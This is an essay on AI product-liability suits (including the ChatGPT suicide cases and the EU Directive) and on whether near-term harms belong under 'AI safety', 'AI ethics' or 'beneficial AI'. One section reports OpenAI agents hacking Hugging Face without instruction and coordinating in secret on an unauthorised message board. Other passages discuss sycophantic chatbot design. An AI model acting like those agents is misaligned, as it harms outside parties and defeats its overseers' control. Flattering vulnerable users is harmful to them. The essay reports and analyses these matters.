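Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributed any cause to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

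Misuse is a normal defence in product liability, but it is generally weaker when the maker could have foreseen the misuse. Car makers, for example, have to consider crashes even though drivers ought not to crash. It would be hard to argue that nobody could foresee a suicidal user of a chatbot that millions of people talk to about their troubles. OpenAI has a better chance of disputing causation, since suicide usually has several causes.

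The courts have since grouped Raine with other cases so that one judge can manage them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, in which five people aged 16 to 48 had died. By early December 2026, as far as news reports show, no court had reached a verdict in Raine or decided whether ChatGPT was defective.

The claimants mainly criticize what their lawyers call a sycophantic design. They argue that OpenAI built a system to please and agree with its users, which is dangerous for someone with delusions or suicidal thoughts. This resembles the faults that Amodei and colleagues traced to a wrong objective, so the claimants have to find the defect in how OpenAI trained and tested the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, which gives the claimants some help because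 it shows that a less flattering version was possible.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", and predicts that this description would decide the cases if a judge accepted it. Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (October 2026) reports a similar argument in Florida, where OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that ChatGPT was not a product, much less a defective one, and that a chatbot was not liable when criminals used factual information. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, even in Florida.

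Some of these claims come from people who never used the chatbot, including a victim's widow who is suing over the Florida shooting. Product liability can help them because many states, including Florida, extend it to bystanders whom the maker could foresee. A safety requirement can therefore protect people other than the customer, whether or not the customer asks for it.

Causation is harder to show when the user committed the violence. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly strengthened his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates are suing, in different courts, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the two cases continue side by side. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he saw whether the model's encouragement of delusions caused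 Adams's death as a somewhat different question from whether it caused her son's suicide.

Lawyers also bring claims that don't require a defective product. The claims in three suits from October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old, include negligence, invasion of privacy and manslaughter as well as product liability (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). Negligence depends on what a careful company would have done, so a judge who decided that ChatGPT was a service rather than a product could still let a negligence claim proceed. In the suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to tell the authorities about a credible threat (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026).

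On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) explain in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states rely on consumer-protection law and accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. The alleged design flaws matter in these suits because they would make the advertising false.

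### What have legislators done?

The European Union has gone furthest in classing software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and it treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A European court therefore need not accept OpenAI's argument about services, though an American court might.

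The Directive's test for a defect resembles the consumer-expectations test. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property.

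The Directive also makes defects easier for claimants to prove. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* adds that the same presumption applies when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a company cannot escape liability by showing that a fault arose after release if the fault came from its own update or from its failure to provide an update that safety required. Machine learning differs from bridge-building in that a company can keep changing its system after release, and this rule keeps the company responsible for those changes.

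Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules, which will matter for chatbots that their makers revise every few months. Each member state must pass its own law to put the Directive into effect. In June 2026 only Hungary had done so, though ten others had published drafts. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

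European product liability law also excludes information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The new Directive excludes media content and e-books. A chatbot is software, and therefore a product, but European courts, which face much the same problem as Conway, have yet to decide whether giving bad advice would make it defective.

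The UK may follow the EU in extending strict product liability to software and AI. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed this in October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027.

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, with a reasonable alternative design as the main test. It would count mental anguish and financial or reputational injury as harm, which goes beyond most existing product law. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue. The bill was still a proposal when the eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, without waiting for federal rules, as Taylor and colleagues put it.

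California has made a smaller change. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Chace feared that people would blame the machine, and this statute prevents defendants from doing so without requiring a new name for the field.

### What does product liability leave out?

Free speech is the most serious American objection to the chatbot cases. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the chatbots write. Judge Conway allowed the company to raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She asked whether a language model's words reflect a human being's expressive choice, and thought the company had not explained its analogies with video games and social media.

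AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called that result unfortunate. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression supported an appeal, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that courts should protect expression consistently, whatever the technology. Because of the settlement, no higher court will review the ruling. If another court treats the output as speech, claims about missing age checks would have a better chance of surviving than claims about what the chatbot wrote. Another possible defence is Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post. According to National Law Review, this defence is very unlikely to work because the claimants are attacking the companies' own designs.

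Product liability law developed to deal with bodily injury and property damage. In most American states, a person who has lost only money cannot use it, so it would not help someone whose loan application a bank's software wrongly rejected. It is also poorly suited to harms spread thinly over many people, because each claimant has to trace a particular loss to a particular product. A translator could not show which program cost her a particular commission, and a slow concentration of power does not injure anyone in the sense the law requires. For reasons like these, product liability does not cover most harms from systems that work as designed.

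Under the comments to the 1998 *Restatement*, a product with a harmful purpose, such as an exploding cigar, may be so dangerous and useless that its design is defective even if no safer version exists. A court could reach the same conclusion about DeepNude, but its victims suffered humiliation, for which product law in most states offers little compensation without a physical injury.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to address some of these gaps by making it easier to prove fault when an AI system violated someone's fundamental rights, for example by discriminating in recruitment. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The preamble to the new Product Liability Directive states that discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves lead to liability under it.

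### How does a discrimination claim differ?

Discrimination has its own law and its own kinds of proof. Under American employment law, a rejected applicant can claim that the employer treated her worse because of her race or sex, which requires evidence of intent. She can also claim disparate impact, which doesn't. Suppose hiring software invites 60 of every 100 white applicants to interview and 30 of every 100 Black applicants. The Black rate is half the white rate, well below the 80% ratio that US agencies use as a rough warning sign, and with enough applicants the gap would be too large to attribute to chance.

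| | Defective design (risk-utility test) | Disparate impact in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant shows | The design caused her injury | A particular practice disadvantages a protected group |
| Usual evidence | Expert testimony about other designs | Selection rates for each group |
| The defendant's answer | The alternative would cost too much or make the product worse | The practice is job-related and a business necessity |
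| Role of a better alternative | Usually part of proving the defect | Can defeat the employer's answer, if the employer refused to adopt it |
| Who normally pays | The manufacturer | The employer |

Design-defect and discrimination claims can both depend on whether somebody could have built the system differently, so an engineer's finding that a hiring program could have used a less biased target would be useful in either. But an employer can lose a discrimination case over software that works exactly as its maker specified, and the applicant need not show physical injury. The software's maker is usually less directly involved, though in 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, proceed with a suit against Workday, which makes software that screens candidates. The judge accepted, at that stage, the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

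This law also has weaknesses. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority they legally could. Job applicants can still bring their own suits against employers, but people outside employment may have less power to sue. For example, a 2001 Supreme Court decision prevents private individuals, including the patients whom the health-risk score ranked too low, from bringing claims based only on unequal effects under the main civil rights law for federally funded services, which covers most hospitals. A product claim would require one of these patients to prove that her low score had led to her illness, and few of them could have known that they had a score.

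## What happens to near-term harms when they are filed under "AI safety"?

A patient whom the health-risk score ranked too low has trouble finding a branch of law that fits her case. Researchers also divide their subject into branches, and a problem that fits none of them may attract little money and few people. In his last step, Chace asked why people working on shorter-term problems should not also use the term "AI safety", as researchers on artificial general intelligence already did.

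### How wide was the name already?

Around 2015, people who feared that AI might wipe out humanity adopted the phrase "AI safety". One long-time member of that community has described the choice as a bid for respectability. The phrase also covered ordinary problems, such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing, which made concern about extinction seem less strange. The choice partly worked, but some researchers came to use the phrase for work unrelated to extinction, and others then popularised "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution.

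The name Chace admired was therefore already a compromise. Some people had also begun to divide the work into "short-term" and "long-term" safety. They put AI ethics in the short-term group with self-driving cars, though researchers on the two subjects had little to do with each other.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, gives a different history. According to *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), she holds that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams were the first to work out what safe algorithms require, and that they always understood safety broadly. In her account, the British government tried to narrow the idea in 2023, when it announced an institute to study technical problems with future advanced systems.

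Both histories have some support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the narrow meaning is as old as the phrase, but the influential 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues was about poor design in real systems. Neither group can claim the name on the grounds that it used it first, so it is more useful to ask how each meaning would affect research on near-term harms.

### The case for the wide meaning

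Harding and Kirk-Giannini approach this as conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask what a word ought to mean, given its purposes, as well as what people now mean by it. They judge each conception by how well it explains what unites the field and helps reduce harm, the two purposes they set for the concept.

They argue that the Catastrophic Conception explains the field poorly. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, which is that its training text contained both. A field that studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss the common cause. The Engineering Conception leaves out a different part of the field, such as philosophical work on whether very capable AI agents would tend to seek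 power.

One practical argument for a wide definition of AI safety compares three imaginary research communities, each organised around a different conception of the field. The community with the wide definition ranks projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. The other two first exclude projects whose harms or methods fall outside their definitions, then rank the rest in the same way, so they are likely to prevent less harm.

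They also suspect that the Catastrophic Conception encourages gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run almost the same experiments on a current model, and only one claims that its results will carry over to more powerful systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that team has done safety research. The claim doesn't reflect the quality of the experiments, and the people most likely to make it already worry about catastrophe.

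The table applies the three conceptions to some possible projects.

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a better target for the health-risk score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drafting a law against arrests based on facial recognition alone | Yes | No | No |
| Working out whether very capable AI agents would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
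| Testing whether current AI agents stay within their permissions | Yes | Only if linked to future catastrophe | Yes |
| Deciding what a bank owes applicants whom its software wrongly refused | No | No | No |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that if people accepted the wide definition, companies would stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Researchers on bias and on catastrophe would publish in the same places, and people who study deceptive AI would learn from existing work on misinformation. Funders would stop requiring applicants to mention catastrophe.

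The explanatory argument is persuasive, but the practical one assumes too much, because the imagined community with the wide definition already ranks projects purely on their merits. A real community might adopt the definition and keep its old priorities, because its funders and senior researchers would be the same people.

Ranking by expected harm could also hurt the near-term work that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to bring in. Suppose someone claims that a project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and a project to prevent a dozen wrongful arrests would rank far below it. Nobody can measure a reduction of one in a million, so the estimate rests on a guess. But researchers who accept such estimates would put bias and privacy at the bottom of a combined list, whereas a separate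 field would at least have its own budget. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the opposite worry, that work on catastrophe would lose out. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, which they suspect it does not deserve, though this too is a guess about expected harm.

### What would still need another name?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest a general reason why their wide definition leaves out questions of legitimacy and justice. Research on preventing an outcome usually assumes that the outcome is harmful and that researchers can tell when it has occurred, so work that questions either assumption often falls outside AI safety.

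Filing near-term harms under "AI safety" would divide the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicted reoffending. Reducing the number of defendants it wrongly labelled high-risk would count as safety research, but asking whether those errors are worse than failing to flag people who reoffend, or whether any statistic can capture fairness, might not. Yet engineers need to answer such questions before they know which errors to reduce.

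Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow one project to belong to several fields, so they can widen AI safety and keep a field of AI ethics alongside it. Chace wanted to replace the name "AI ethics" with the new names. Their paper supports his view that bias is a safety problem, but it gives a reason to keep "AI ethics", since some of the questions excluded from AI safety would otherwise belong to no field.

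### Who sets the agenda?

In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, used "safety" in the wide sense when she called on governments to address the "full spectrum" of AI risk, from threats to humanity to threats to vulnerable groups. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, grants that AI should be safe and that uniting the two camps was clever politics, but he expects the word "safety" to narrow what people can ask for.

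Brian Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, bases his warning on the work of the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s, President Truman's administration spoke of a "right to safety", defined as freedom from "lawless violence", in order to protect Black Americans from white mobs. Murakawa argues that this definition made state violence look legitimate as long as officials followed procedure. The aim shifted from ending violence to modernising the police, and many reformers could only check how fairly officials searched, arrested and imprisoned each person. Chen fears that campaigners on AI will likewise be left with audits, standards and reporting requirements, and will be unable to challenge mass surveillance or the declining power of workers.

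Facial recognition illustrates Chen's objection. A safety programme could reduce false matches and forbid arrests based on a match alone, as Detroit has done. Neither reform would help someone who thinks the police should not be able to identify everyone at a protest. But Chen's historical parallel is only one case, and safety rules can be radical. Many governments have banned asbestos outright because it kills people. His objection applies best where nobody suffers an injury that an inspector could record, as when an employer uses software to watch its staff more closely. "Ethics" has a similar weakness, since the consultants in the mulching satire carried out audits too.

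Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson would keep the term "AI safety" but change the research agenda. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), an editorial in *Science*, noted that large AI companies claimed to be investing heavily in safety while they cut the trust and safety teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Lazar and Nelson considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical one, which would also study the institutions that use AI. If they are right about the agenda, bias researchers who adopted the name "AI safety" in 2023 would have joined a field with little interest in their methods.

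Others distrust the people who made the narrow meaning influential. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Timnit Gebru (2022) criticises effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. She describes it as overwhelmingly white and male, and argues that its growing influence on AI research has created a race to spread harmful systems.

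In the Scientific American opinion essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also treat talk of extinction as a distraction. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and Bender is a linguist. They want policymakers to focus on harms such as wrongful arrest, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers.

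One of their examples complicates any appeal to safety. To stop a chatbot from producing its most toxic output, companies pay contractors to label examples of it, and the work is repetitive, often traumatic and badly paid. The labeling makes the product safer for users but harms workers they never see. An engineer who counted only harm to users would record an improvement. The wide definition also covers harm to the contractors, but whoever lists the losses has to think of them.

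### Does concern about extinction crowd out present harms?

Hanna and Bender assume that attention to extinction takes attention away from existing harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that it could also have the opposite effect. If people have a fixed amount of concern for AI, more for one cause means less for the other. But people alarmed about extinction might also come to think that AI in general deserves attention, and some of that attention would go to bias and privacy.

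He cites two early studies, both from 2023. Grunewald looked at several signs of support for AI ethics after two open letters that spring about the dangers of advanced AI. Attention to AI ethics and resources for it both seemed to have grown substantially by the end of the year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing AI ethics problems.

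Häggström does not think that this settles the matter. Interest in AI generally was growing in 2023, so the letters may not have caused the increase, and what people support in an experiment may differ from what they pay for. Both studies also concern public attention, which can expand, while a company's research budget for next year is usually fixed. Chace's proposal could make crowding out more likely, because it would merge two separately funded fields into one whose members had to compete for the same grants.

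Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics. This may be because people whose concerns already get attention have less reason to complain. There are exceptions on the safety side. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause extinction, told Albergotti he suspected that bias researchers were broadening every term for his cause to kill it.

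### Would separate names work better?

Yudkowsky wants one name for preventing AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks' AI systems grant loans fairly, because the risks are different and people should think about them differently. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, would go further and name the particular concern, so that someone worried about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes.

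Aguirre's advice suits near-term harms because many of them already have plain names. A police chief learns more from "wrongful arrest" than from "AI ethics" or "AI safety". But people can name a harm only after someone has noticed it. Nobody had a name for what was wrong with the health-risk score until Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same score, which they could do because they were studying bias in algorithms generally. Researchers who look for unknown harms need a broader label.

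Albergotti, who sides with Yudkowsky, asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and reduce carbon emissions. He argues that no agency could do all that, and that the people who guard against AI-assisted bioweapons should not also have to decide how much ethnic diversity an image generator shows.

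The United States has a separate agency for discrimination at work, so the comparison is a good argument for dividing up the tasks, but it does not show that the harms divide so neatly. For example, a safety harness made for the average man may fail to protect a woman. Since January 2025, OSHA has required protective equipment on construction sites to fit the person using it, and it did not have to take over all of discrimination law to do so.

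Defining "AI safety" broadly also carries a political risk. Someone at a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti of a worry that conservatives would come to equate AI safety with "woke AI". Work on bioweapons risks could then lose support because of a dispute about pictures, and work on near-term harms could lose support in the same way. The British and American governments have since removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

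### Safetywashing

Companies can misuse "safety" as they misuse "ethics". Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, compared the practice to greenwashing, such as when the oil company Chevron spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertisements about it.

People disagree about what counts as safetywashing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a company could talk about distant catastrophes while it resists effective regulation. Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* (2023) includes almost the reverse in its list of possible tactics, where a company says "safety" when it means that its AI is unbiased or not hateful. By that standard, Chace's proposal would itself lead to safetywashing. A commenter on Vaintrob's essay objected that a company trying to make AI harmless in the future had better make it harmless now. The commenter also distinguished safetywashing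 from greenwashing, because anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but it is hard to prove that a company is doing AI safety wrong when people do not yet know the right way to do it.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) use "safetywashing" to mean passing off ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. To measure part of the problem, they examined how far scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, follow general ability.

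They first gave each model a capability score. They collected results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the results on a common scale, and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation:

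ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they have little relation to each other. The invented example below has five models.

| Rank by capability | Rank on benchmark A | Rank on benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
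| 5 | 4 | 4 |

For benchmark A the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For benchmark B they add up to 14, so ρ is 0.3. A company could improve its score on A just by training a bigger model, while a better score on B probably reflects something else. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

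Two of the benchmarks measure how much people like a model's answers, which researchers often treat as a sign that the model follows human wishes. In MT-Bench, a language model grades the answers to 80 questions, using criteria based on human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Scores correlated with capability at 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, and about as strongly with the amount of computing used in training. Ren and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks largely measure capability.

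The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may have changed, though anyone can repeat the method on newer models. The choice of benchmarks also matters, since few people outside the field would consider a vote for the better chatbot a test of safety. Such votes may even reward harmful behavior, because people like flattery, and the families suing OpenAI argue that ChatGPT was harmful because it agreed with its users too readily.

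Ren and colleagues would reserve "AI safety" for research goals that are measurably separate from general improvements in ability. Their rule makes safetywashing harder, but it fits some near-term harms badly. A project to make facial recognition more accurate could prevent wrongful arrests, yet it would look like ordinary capability research. Under the design-defect argument, by contrast, preventing harm is part of good engineering, so a company can describe almost any better product as a safer one. Outsiders will need figures on actual injuries to check the claim.

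### When the distant harm arrives

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been evaluating the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board they were not supposed to have. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They depended on OpenAI for access and spent six days on its premises, but their report is still better evidence than the company's word alone.

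For years, AI agents that ignore their limits were a standard example of a long-term concern. In this attack, the harm was immediate, had a known victim and fell far short of a catastrophe. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, the capabilities were advanced but the impact was near. Häggström had already suggested dropping "long-term" in 2024 because experts were forecasting powerful AI sooner than before, and the attack now supports his suggestion too.

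It also weakens a claim that critics of AI safety have often made, as when Hanna and Bender wrote of "the fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue". People can no longer dismiss harm from agents acting outside their instructions as imaginary, and those who care only about present harms now have a reason to study it. The agents were not all-powerful, though, and the attack does not show that AI will one day threaten everyone's life.

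The computer scientist Andrew Ng had proposed the name "responsible AI" the year before. Ng (2025), in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, argues that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. People can use it for deepfake pornography, addictive apps or unreliable medical diagnoses, and he wants to stamp out such uses. He prefers "responsible AI" because it reminds people of their duty not to build harmful applications. The name would address Chace's worry that outsiders will blame the machine, although that duty is an ethical one.

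Ng's argument works for software that does what its users ask. He makes an exception for things like aeroplanes, which can be unsafe even with a careful and skilled pilot because of how they are built. OpenAI's agents look more like the aeroplane than the laptop, since nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. A chatbot that flatters every user in every app also has a fault that its maker is best placed to correct.

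Researchers would still need different skills to study different harms if all of them were called AI safety. To understand the attack, Wijk and colleagues had to study how the agents reasoned and worked together, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health-risk score by comparing patients' medical records. Both investigations fit Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety, even though the agents were taking part in a test, because the definition covers harm from developing AI as well as from deploying it. Hugging Face, however, had never agreed to be part of that test. OpenAI's engineers can put tighter limits on the agents, but engineering cannot settle what the company owed Hugging Face, or who outside OpenAI should have a say before it runs another such test.

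## Is "beneficial AI" a better name?

Chace's other suggested name, "beneficial AI", seems to prompt people to ask whether a test like OpenAI's is worth the risk. AI researchers already knew the phrase when he suggested it, largely from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

### From an open letter to Asilomar

More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. More than 11,000 people have now signed it. Nick Bostrom and Oren Etzioni, who publicly disagreed in 2016 about the danger of superhuman AI, both signed. The signatories wrote that AI researchers had mostly worked on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and recommended research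 on making systems robust and beneficial. They explained this as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the agenda behind the letter in an article with the same title. Their short-term priorities include studying whether job losses would fall unevenly by race, class and gender, and how to protect privacy when software can interpret phone calls and camera footage. They do not list biased decisions by software. They put privacy and liability under the heading "Law and Ethics Research", so they treated ethics as part of beneficial AI rather than a rival name for it.

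One of their examples shows that people can fail to notice a benefit. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly deaths on US roads, the makers "might get not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". The families of those who died would know whom to sue, but most people whom the cars saved would never find out that they had been saved.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference called Beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, with sessions on jobs, superintelligence, law and ethics (Conn, *Beneficial AI 2017*, 2017). The participants' discussions led to the 23 principles in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). According to the first, researchers should aim for "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Safety and privacy both appear under the heading "Ethics and Values". The institute held its next conference, Beneficial AGI 2019,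 in Puerto Rico two months before Chace's article. Chace mentioned Puerto Rico as a place where AI ethicists met, so he may have picked up the phrase there.

### Machines that pursue our objectives

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the Asilomar conference, gave "beneficial AI" a more exact meaning. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. On this model, a machine is intelligent if we can expect its actions to achieve its own objectives. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, he proposes that machines are beneficial "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our ...".

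A machine can achieve its stated objective without being beneficial, because people rarely manage to state everything they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that programmers can state the objective fully for a game like Go but almost never for a real-world task. In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, he called the standard model "a poor engineering approach" because a more capable machine does more damage when its objective is wrong. This is very close to Chace's view that harmful AI is badly designed AI.

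Russell sets out his alternative in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do.

A recommender, the software that chooses what a social media user sees next, illustrates the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can show a woman either angry political videos or cooking videos for an evening. She will click more on the angry ones. There is a 60% chance that she will be glad she watched them, which is worth 2 units to her, and a 40% chance that she will regret it, which is worth −4. The cooking videos are sure to be worth 0.5. Asking her which she wants is worth −0.1, because the question is a slight nuisance.

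| What the recommender does | Expected value to her |
|---|---|
| Shows the angry videos | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 |
| Shows the cooking videos | 0.5 |
| Asks first, then shows what she wants | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.3 |

A recommender built to maximise clicks shows the angry videos without asking, because her regret doesn't enter its calculation. One built on Russell's model asks, because it is uncertain what she wants and her answer is worth more than the nuisance of asking her. For similar reasons, Russell and his colleagues have shown mathematically that a machine uncertain about our preferences has an incentive to let us switch it off. These results hold only under simplifying assumptions, and the example assumes that she knows what she wants. Russell concedes in BBC Science Focus that people make mistakes and change their minds, and that a machine might satisfy them by altering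 their preferences.

Russell thinks recommenders already do this. He says they learn to make users more predictable, and have pushed the political views of hundreds of millions of people towards extremes. The evidence for such a large effect is thin. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes a study by Russell and colleagues in which some recommenders did try to shift users' preferences, but the users were simulated. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, attributes the effects of social media to the combination of platform design and people's behaviour. For example, US politicians found that uncivil posts got more attention.

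The weaker claim that clicks are a poor measure of benefit is easier to defend. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives a mathematical model of a platform designed to please its users, but whose operators can observe only how much people use it. In the model, some users spend long sessions on the platform and get very little out of them. Changes to the platform can also steadily increase use until people suddenly quit. The health-risk score had a similar problem, because it measured spending when the hospital wanted to know about illness.

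Russell also applied the idea to a case of racial harm. In the Carnegie Council interview, he recalled that Google's software had classified a human being as a gorilla. Developers typically train such software to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats every mistake as equally bad. With about 20,000 categories, there are some 400 million ways to mistake one thing for another, and nobody has written down how bad each would be. Russell wanted software that allows for not knowing how bad a mistake would be, by declining to label some pictures or asking a person about them. He admitted that the technology did not yet exist.

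### What the name has in its favour

A system that does nothing can be safe but not beneficial. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes this point about very advanced AI, which would harm nobody if nobody built it. The point applies equally to present systems. A chatbot that refused every health question would never give bad medical advice, but it would be useless to the hundreds of millions of people who ask such questions. A team that had to show a benefit would also need to count the people its chatbot failed to help.

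The name also prompts people to ask whether a system should exist. The consultants in the mulching satire could describe their client's software as fair, accountable and transparent, but would have had more trouble describing it as beneficial to the people it selected. Russell has used the word in this way about autonomous weapons. He argued in the Carnegie Council interview that AAAI, an association of AI researchers, should oppose them because its charter commits it to promoting the "beneficial use" of AI. Despite that commitment, he and others had been trying for years, without success, to get the association to take a position.

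Chace cared more about tone. He had complained that "ethics" makes people moralise, and he hoped the new names would make the discussion somewhat less heated. An engineer may well prefer to hear that her product could do more good than that it is unethical. But "beneficial AI", like "safety", may lose that advantage once somebody identifies a person the product has harmed.

Talk of benefits can also make people too forgiving of harm. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and finds that industry witnesses often described benefits that did not yet exist. It argues that such talk makes present harms seem worth accepting. The possible benefits are large. Russell calculates that raising everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living would be worth $13.5 quadrillion. He doesn't use the figure to excuse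 harms, but the cost of a wrongful arrest would be negligible in any calculation that included both.

### Beneficial for whom?

Russell's definition refers to "our" objectives, and the simplest version of his theory has one person and one machine. Most systems that cause near-term harm affect many people with different interests.

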